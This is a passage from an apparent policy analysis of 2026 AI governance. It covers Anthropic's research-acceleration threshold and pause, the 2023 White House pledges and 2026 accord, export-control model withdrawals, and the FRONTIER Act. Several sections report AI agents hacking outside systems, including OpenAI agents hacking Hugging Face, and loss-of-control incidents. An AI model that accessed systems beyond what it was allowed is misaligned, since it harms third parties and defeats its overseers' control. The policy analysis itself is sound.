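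Anthropic has since asked for much more, but still argues against a full stop. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation to slow it down.

### The AI research threshold in November 2026

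Anthropic's policy treats the AI research threshold as crossed if, for example, the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. The July revision added that steady progress does not count, even if it would have slowed without AI's help.

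On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Its 26 October filing had not included the warning, according to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). The company also disclosed that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had now met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In an assessment published the day before, Anthropic had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

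METR had reached a similar view from outside Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. The public could not check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence could be read in several ways, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

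The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that honest findings would come more easily once they had less serious consequences for the company. Under the new policy, the finding called for work on the projects in the last row of the first table, whereas a comparable finding under the old policy would have called for security that he thought impossible without a long pause. But Anthropic made the announcement while selling shares, and US law penalises companies that leave out important risks when they do so. That legal duty may explain Anthropic's candour just as well as the policy change does.

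On 30 November Anthropic slowed down even though it had removed its pause commitment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases instead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

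Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic held back a model to work on much the same problems that the commitment had covered. This time the company had not promised to stop, and it chose when to do so, for how long, and what would count as enough progress.

The company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, which does not support the fear that pausing alone would badly damage it. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours of a breakthrough against encryption may also have affected the price. If investors were calm because they thought a six-week delay would cost the company little, the delay was also a weak signal, since a signal of this kind is convincing only to the extent that it costs the company money.

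Anthropic did appear to be making the leader's offer that Karnofsky had described. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model could help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a wait of 14 days, and the difference is a fair measure of how much less it is willing to do without its competitors.

Others had already questioned Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX had responded favourably to the September essay, so there was some agreement among competitors about slowing down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supported several of Amodei's legislative proposals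 but considered even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

### What competitors and lawmakers made of it

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports, and feared that they would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Neither effect is clear so far. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had competitor clauses before the February 2026 rewrite, so those clauses cannot be a response to it. When Williams and Freund wrote, no other frontier developer published a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Large developers have to give regulators some similar information, through confidential summaries under California's SB 53 and model reports under the European code. The law may therefore have done more than Anthropic's example to get developers to report this kind of information, though mostly out of public view.

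The rewrite also exposed a weakness in SB 53. California can penalise a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the act, but perhaps not for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its voluntary policy. A company can therefore leave its ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce.

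A lawmaker could conclude that companies' safety standards are empty promises, since Anthropic stopped promising to meet the most demanding ones even if its competitors don't. A lawmaker could also conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low without a law that binds their competitors too. Karnofsky thought there was truth in both conclusions, and that regulators would be better off knowing it.

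The second lesson is more convincing when a company supports a law that would bind itself. Anthropic did so in June and again in November, when Amodei opposed letting a federal law broadly override stricter state rules or weaken companies' liability for harm. A sceptic could still suspect that the market leader wants rules its competitors would find harder to meet. Karnofsky observed that policymakers much prefer to require what companies already do. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards from its promises to its recommendations, which made them look less like existing practice and so probably made them harder to put into law.

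There is little sign that any lawmaker drew either lesson from the rewrite. New York's governor signed the weakened RAISE Act a month later, but she had agreed the previous December to weaken it. The British MPs who called for legislation in November came closest to the second lesson, but they drew it from Britain's experience with testing. California's December bill for AI "speed limits" uses the same phrase as Amodei's essay, though its sponsors had probably begun work on the bill before he published the essay. Anthropic plans to publish its own policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

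## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

AI companies also made safety promises directly to President Joe Biden in 2023 and President Donald Trump in 2026. Biden issued a binding order about three months after the first promises. Trump opposed new legislation when he signed the second set, and over the next nine weeks he added only voluntary deadlines.

### Eight commitments in 2023

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. As summarised by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the companies promised to:

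1. test their models, with help from outsiders, for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks;
2. share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from thieves and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and the results of safety tests;
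7. research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

The companies agreed to test their models, but none of the eight items specified a test result that would stop a release, so these are not if-then commitments.

The July commitments applied only to models more powerful than every model then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never expected to overtake GPT-4 would have promised almost nothing. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than a company's own best model.

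The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They therefore presented binding rules as the expected successor to voluntary commitments, much as METR and Hubinger would that autumn.

### The executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. A year later, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) reported that federal agencies had completed more than 100 actions under it. The part of the order closest to the companies' promises relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. This part required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests.

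Those duties closely match the first three commitments. The order also directed the Commerce Department to prepare guidance on watermarking, the subject of the fifth commitment. But it required only disclosure for frontier models.

The White House had announced in July that it was already preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, so the promises did not persuade it to regulate. They probably made the order easier to write and harder to oppose. A company that had just promised to test its models and share what it learned would have looked inconsistent if it objected to a requirement to report the results.

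Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Nobody withdrew the companies' voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues note, so the commitments outlasted the binding rule. One president can issue an executive order and the next can cancel it. A statute would have been harder to undo, but it would have needed a majority in Congress, which neither the pledge nor the order had produced. The order's most lasting effect may be its computing threshold, since California used the same figure in SB 1047 and SB 53.

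### Whether the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues, who included Rishi Bommasani of the California report, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

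The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so most of what the companies promised was achievable.

The companies scored especially poorly on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent. It covered three questions, so the 16 companies together earned about 8 of a possible 48 points. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other 11, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

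A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a careful company might say little about its security. Some of the 11 hardly develop models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The scoring could also be generous, because a modest programme could earn the same point for advancing AI safety research as a large one.

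The study also cannot establish whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later helped fund the Active Site trial, had the six highest scores, each at least 60 percent. Companies that had signed early also tended to score higher. These companies may have cared most about safety, or had the most staff to write about it, and might have done the same work without a pledge.

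Wang and colleagues blamed much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, since the White House had set up no way to monitor them or report progress to the public. They recommended more precise wording, commitments suited to each company's business, and evidence that outsiders could check, such as a public report six months after signing. Without such evidence, legislators could not tell whether voluntary measures were enough, and neither side of the argument could use the pledge's record to persuade the other.

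### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems, Trump signed a new agreement with the leaders of six companies. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

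Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The text fills one page, with a second for signatures. Trump posted it on his Truth Social site, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, hosts a copy. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits" at length:

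1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or gain access to systems in unintended ways.
2. *An internal team.* This team checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent party assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
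4. *A board committee.* Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

The last three layers address a weakness in the voluntary frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve of these frameworks in 2025, and seven scored zero for internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes internal audit as an independent check on a company's governance, risk management and controls that reports directly to the board. The paper argues that a carefully designed internal audit function could give boards and regulators more confidence in the whole system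 of safeguards than outside evaluations alone.

But the four layers contain no capability threshold, no required safeguard and no condition for stopping. All six companies had already promised more by joining the Seoul commitments, which include a condition for stopping. The layers also do not mention the security of model weights, which scored poorly in the study of the 2023 pledge.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
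|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 6 |
| Main subjects | Testing, security, public information, research | Controls, audits, board oversight |
| Who checks | Nobody | Auditors whom the company hires, and its own board |
| What the public receives | Reports on capabilities, limits and tests | **No report required by the four layers** |
| Expected law | Commitments last until regulations replace them | Writing the steps into law "may make sense" |
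| Government's next step | Binding executive order after three months | Voluntary deadlines after nine weeks |

The 2026 pledge was reportedly Zuckerberg's idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner the week before the signing, and Stan relays reports that Zuckerberg pitched it there and later drafted it. A pledge proposed, written and signed in about a week was unlikely to contain detailed standards.

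Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice a year earlier, complaining of legal uncertainty. The code also calls for independent testing and internal checks, so Meta cannot have been objecting to outside scrutiny itself. A pledge without legal force avoids that uncertainty, and its drafters can leave out anything the company dislikes.

### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said it was "almost like a constitution, in a way" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). Courts can enforce a constitution, but the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach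 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

A company could still get into legal trouble for lying about its compliance, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims. Announcing an independent audit that never took place would therefore be much riskier than commissioning a weak one.

Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies. His administration has since set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. On 3 December, after meeting the six companies, it announced dates for each part of the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

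| Part of the accord | What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Set up the staff who will watch over its models' safety | December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Choose and hire one | December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safeguards | December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Adopt its own minimum standards for these safeguards | January 2027 |
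| Board committee | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying | January 2027 |

The dates partly correct the main fault of the 2023 commitments, because someone in government is now tracking the companies' progress. In January, outsiders will be able to see whether each company has announced a roadmap and probably whether it has hired an auditor. But they may learn nothing about the auditors' findings, because the companies set no date for finishing an audit and the published list includes no promise to release the results.

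The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be checking its own work.

### What would count as an audit

In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm complains that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both comply after audits of very different quality, and a customer who read only the favourable conclusions would not know the difference. For example, one company might hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks.

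Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose commercial relationships and have their work independently reviewed. She also mentions accreditation, which her firm, Schellman, already has. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance services, so strict rules about who may audit would bring it customers and keep out some competitors. Her description of the gap is still accurate, as the wording of the third layer shows. Her remedy deserves more suspicion, especially where it would favour established audit firms over small research groups that know more about how AI models behave. She accepts that neither auditing expertise nor knowledge of AI models is enough by itself.

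Under the accord, even a completely independent and well-qualified auditor would still check only whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company designs a filter to block 70 percent of requests for help with a biological weapon, and the auditor finds that it blocks 72 percent. The filter would pass. Whether 70 percent is enough depends on how much harm the remaining requests could do, and the company decides that when it sets its own standards. A financial auditor works in a similar way but checks a company's accounts against rules that other people wrote.

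The accord could still help create better auditors. Williams and Freund argued that commitments to hire outside reviewers would encourage organisations to develop the necessary skills, and six of the richest companies in the industry have now made such a commitment. Accountants are already preparing for the work. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the certifier AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

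### The accord as a first step

Rugaber and colleagues report that the accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This is weaker than the 2023 wording, which assumed that regulation would come, but it lets a signatory support a law later without contradicting the accord. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it "a start" and said that people were still discussing how to address the risks.

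On this reading, audits become routine, companies learn what audits cost, and legislators can require them with less resistance. Hubinger and METR proposed the same mechanism for safety frameworks in 2023, and California's SB 53 suggests that it can work when the legal requirement is light. An early version of that bill would have required audits from 2030. If six large developers have auditors by January 2027, the sponsor of a new bill could reasonably ask for an earlier date.

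Amodei's later behaviour fits this reading. In a November essay, he cited the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. He also proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Signing a voluntary accord did not reduce the need for a law, at least in his view. But he had already asked for legislation in June, so the accord did not give him the idea.

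Microsoft, which had not signed, went further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, which calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards that companies are already developing, which is very close to the original theory. It cites the recent loss-of-control incidents and AI's growing ability to find security flaws as its reasons.

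### The accord as a substitute

Trump, however, promised earlier on the day of the signing that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and he rejected calls for guardrails. At the press conference he defended self-policing, saying that the models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to get into them. That is a reasonable argument for using the companies' expertise, but the accord assumes that an outside auditor can do the job.

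Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as settled and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete, and called consensus "elusive". He gave the lack of consensus as a reason not to legislate, while Trump claimed the same day that there was "a lot of commonality" among the companies.

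The accord reflected fairly little agreement. Amodei thinks the industry must slow down, while Trump thinks the United States is in a race with China in which only first place counts. Both could sign because the accord does not mention speed. Unlike an if-then commitment, it also specifies no test result that would oblige them to act, so they can disagree indefinitely without either side breaking the accord.

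Outside the government, some people welcomed the accord because it was not a law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that "charts a path toward a self-regulation standard". He added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Supporters who want self-regulation have no reason to see the accord as a step towards binding rules.

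Shortly before the signing, Wheeler argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, that the companies could not be left to police themselves and that AI labs needed to make decisions in the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar criticism afterwards, saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

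### Testing the two readings

There is little evidence so far that the accord has substituted for legislation by displacing a law that would otherwise have passed. Duball describes Congress as already at an impasse and calls the accord a stopgap. Trump opposed federal legislation both before and after the signing, so the accord cannot explain his position.

The pledge may have made that position easier to hold. Public concern about AI had grown sharply, and Trump had invited the executives to the White House partly to address it. Afterwards he could point to a signed document instead of explaining why he was doing nothing. The pledge could plausibly have displaced regulation in this way, but two months is too short a period to measure the effect, particularly since members of Congress have continued to propose bills.

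The history of the 2023 pledge suggests that whether a voluntary pledge leads to binding rules depends more on the president than on the pledge itself. The 2023 pledge and the 2026 accord were both vague, and neither set out penalties. Biden's administration wanted binding rules and used the companies' promises to help write some. Trump's administration did not want them, cancelled Biden's order and produced a voluntary accord. The companies were about as willing to sign both times, and five of the six signatories in 2026, all except xAI, had also signed in 2023.

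The accord could nevertheless affect a future fight over mandatory audits. If the first audits use clear standards and their results become public, legislators will have a working example to copy. If each company writes its own standard and keeps the report private, companies can still tell legislators that they already have independent auditors. A bill with a stricter definition of an audit would look like an extra burden on companies that had volunteered, and its sponsors would have to explain why the existing audits were inadequate without having seen them.

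## Incidents, emergency controls and bills in Congress in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and pressed OpenAI to restrict another, while continuing to oppose binding rules for AI. In Congress, members of both parties wrote a bill that would make safety frameworks a national legal duty. Most of this government action followed evidence that AI could break into computer systems. The designers of the frameworks had expected such action to follow when a model crossed a company's threshold, but no federal official appears to have cited a company's threshold or risk report as a reason for acting.

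| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws |
| April | Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws |
| Early June | Trump signs an executive order on early government access to leading models |
| 4 June | Two House members publish a draft of the Great American AI Act |
| 12 June | Export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models |
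| 26 June | OpenAI confirms a restricted release of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Anthropic's two models return |
| 23 July | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| September | Company leaders call for slower development; six companies sign the White House accord |
| October | Politico publishes Anthropic's draft bill; House Democrats question five companies about incidents |
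| 3 November | Democrats win control of Congress |

### Why software flaws were persuasive

According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026), the White House's first request of the year, a March roadmap, concentrated on helping the industry, with some safeguards. The roadmap had little to do with preventing catastrophe.

In April, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview was extraordinarily good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Safety frameworks had encouraged such testing and publication, but Anthropic did not report that the model had crossed a threshold, because it had removed cyberattacks from the risks covered by its policy two months earlier.

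This evidence was much easier to check than the evidence about biological weapons. The Active Site trial had taken eight weeks of laboratory work and still produced an ambiguous result. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can test whether the flaw is real without trusting the company that built the model. They then know that the model can find real flaws, but they can't tell how much damage attackers would do with it, since defenders can use it too.

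Trump's executive order addressed this danger. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the order aimed to oversee the cybersecurity risks from the most advanced models. It created a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws. It also called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release.

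Just Security notes that both parts are explicitly voluntary and that the order says it does not create a mandatory licence. Trump could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order cited no statute that provided it.

### Two models withdrawn and one restricted

Days later the Commerce Department found it could use the export control statute. The Brennan Center calls the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Lee (2026) reports in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. They returned after 19 days.

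Anthropic had released the models under its own safety policy, so the government overruled the company's judgement. The government's reasons are disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) attributes the decision to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously alarmed and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Anthropic had refused the military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

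On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration. Spite alone would not explain that pressure, since OpenAI was not a party to the earlier dispute. OpenAI objected to making such a process "the long-term default", but thought that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access. RANE warned that restrictions like these could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

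Observers with different politics saw the new arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had predicted this when Trump signed the order. An October Lawfare analysis also described a licensing system in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* called it a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House shapes the industry case by case without spelling out the rules.

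The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details. Officials may have privately borrowed capability thresholds from the companies. If so, the thresholds helped produce a rule, but because the rule is secret, other companies and the public cannot see what the government considers dangerous or challenge it.

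These events don't fit the theory well. The government restricted models without first persuading the industry, Congress or the public that they were dangerous. It could do this because export controls already existed, and an administration that rejects binding AI rules in principle can still use an old law in an emergency.

### The Hugging Face hack and the calls to slow down

Unlike a test score, the Hugging Face hack that OpenAI disclosed in late July had a victim outside OpenAI. Safety researchers had been warning about this kind of failure, and it happened without anyone trying to misuse the model.

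At a panel on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent "in a matter of weeks". Arnold considered companies' voluntary reports insufficient and called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more information about models that companies use internally. The public had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a voluntary report, but OpenAI had chosen when to publish it and how much to include.

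In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior Democrats on House committees wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). They asked for details of the companies' security practices and of cases in which AI tools had done things their designers did not intend.

By then some of the companies' leaders were asking for restraint themselves. Amodei's September essay on slowing development drew favourable replies from the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX. This was probably the closest that leading competitors had come to consensus on the risk, but it did not lead to consensus on a rule, because each leader could want everyone to slow down while expecting to lose ground by slowing down first.

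### The bill in the House

Work on a federal law had started before the hack. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

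Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and other House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said she was open to changes but that something had to happen that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

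Seven weeks later the two of them, with two more members from each party, introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a product of the larger draft. Obernolte said it was meant to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers clear rules and keep the United States ahead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him on how fast AI is progressing, but not on any model that had crossed a threshold.

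The companies' influence is much clearer in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A large developer would have to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, which is California's exact wording. The framework would have to identify the company's risk thresholds and explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally.

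| Provision | Where it comes from | What the bill adds |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Biden's 2023 order, then California | The government may raise the figure but **not lower it** |
| Published framework with thresholds | Company frameworks, through SB 53 | Federal minimum requirements |
| Annual audit of compliance | An early version of SB 53 | A published report, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Older industries and state laws | 72 hours; **no injury needed** for stolen weights or loss of control |
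| Registration | New York | A penalty of $10,000 a day instead of $1,000 |
| Licensed verifiers | The June draft | They judge whether the safeguards are **good enough** |
| Emergency orders | Not in company frameworks | The government can stop a model |

The bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose incidents. Large developers, defined as those that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, would need frameworks and annual audits. The highest tier, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would add the verifiers.

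Counting spending improves on the June draft, which used annual revenue of $500 million, as California does. A start-up that earns $60 million and spends $2 billion on training would be exempt from California's main duties but not from the federal ones. But officials could only raise the thresholds, so they could not extend the rules to a new class of dangerous models that cost less to train, which Anthropic itself expects to emerge.

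The bill's federal minimum requirements could matter more than the powers it takes from the states. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write them, and could make companies describe their thresholds in comparable terms, which California's law does not do. The bill itself does not require any particular safeguard at any threshold, so a company that crossed one would have to do whatever its own framework had promised.

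If the bill had been in force, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack within 72 hours, because the bill's definition of an incident includes loss of control of a frontier model. Theft of model weights would also count, even if no one was hurt. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that published its framework a month late could owe about $30 million.

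### What a verifier could and could not do

An ordinary audit under the bill would check whether a company had followed its own framework. The independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would also assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. This goes beyond the White House accord, whose auditors check only that controls are operating as intended.

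The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Companies have generally avoided stating such a comparison, so this would be progress, but the standard is permissive. A model that promises $50 billion in benefits and has a 4 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $40 billion. A $1 billion safeguard that cut the chance to 1 percent would reduce the expected loss by $30 billion, but the definition would not require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The definition also allows benefits to the company's customers to offset harm to people who never used the model.

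Verifiers would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If they found a serious weakness, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough, and the company would have to publish a redacted version of the original report.

Under the bill, a company could face penalties for refusing to hire a verifier or give it access, but the bill lists no penalty for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. It does direct the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. Without such rules, a company whose safeguards a verifier found inadequate might be embarrassed, but it could carry on until the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

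Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, defends the use of competing private verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than legislators can revise laws, so verifiers should be able to improve their methods over time. He also wants them to be accountable for real-world outcomes.

The bill would hold verifiers accountable almost entirely through their licences. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, so it would have a good reason to report weaknesses. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Each company would also choose its own verifier, so a strict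 one might lose business. Anthropic's June proposal had suggested random assignment among highly rated evaluators to avoid this.

### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". California and New York had removed this power from their laws.

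The process begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. A company that asked for a hearing within 10 days would get a decision within another 30, and the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

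The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this is less demanding than "imminent" suggests, because the risk must exist now but the disaster need not be close. A secretary could argue that a model with a 15 percent chance of being dangerous already meets the definition. Courts could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and they could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The power might therefore work even when test results are ambiguous, but this also makes it easier to abuse.

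The bill would also bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. If the administration used export controls for that purpose again, the company could ask a court to declare the action unenforceable. An administration could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping valuable technology away from foreign rivals.

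This part of the bill could attract people who disagree about AI's dangers. Those who fear a catastrophe would get a legal power to prevent one, while those who fear the government would get written reasons, time limits and review by a judge. The events of June gave both groups a reason to want a statute, although those events had nothing to do with a company's threshold.

### Anthropic's draft

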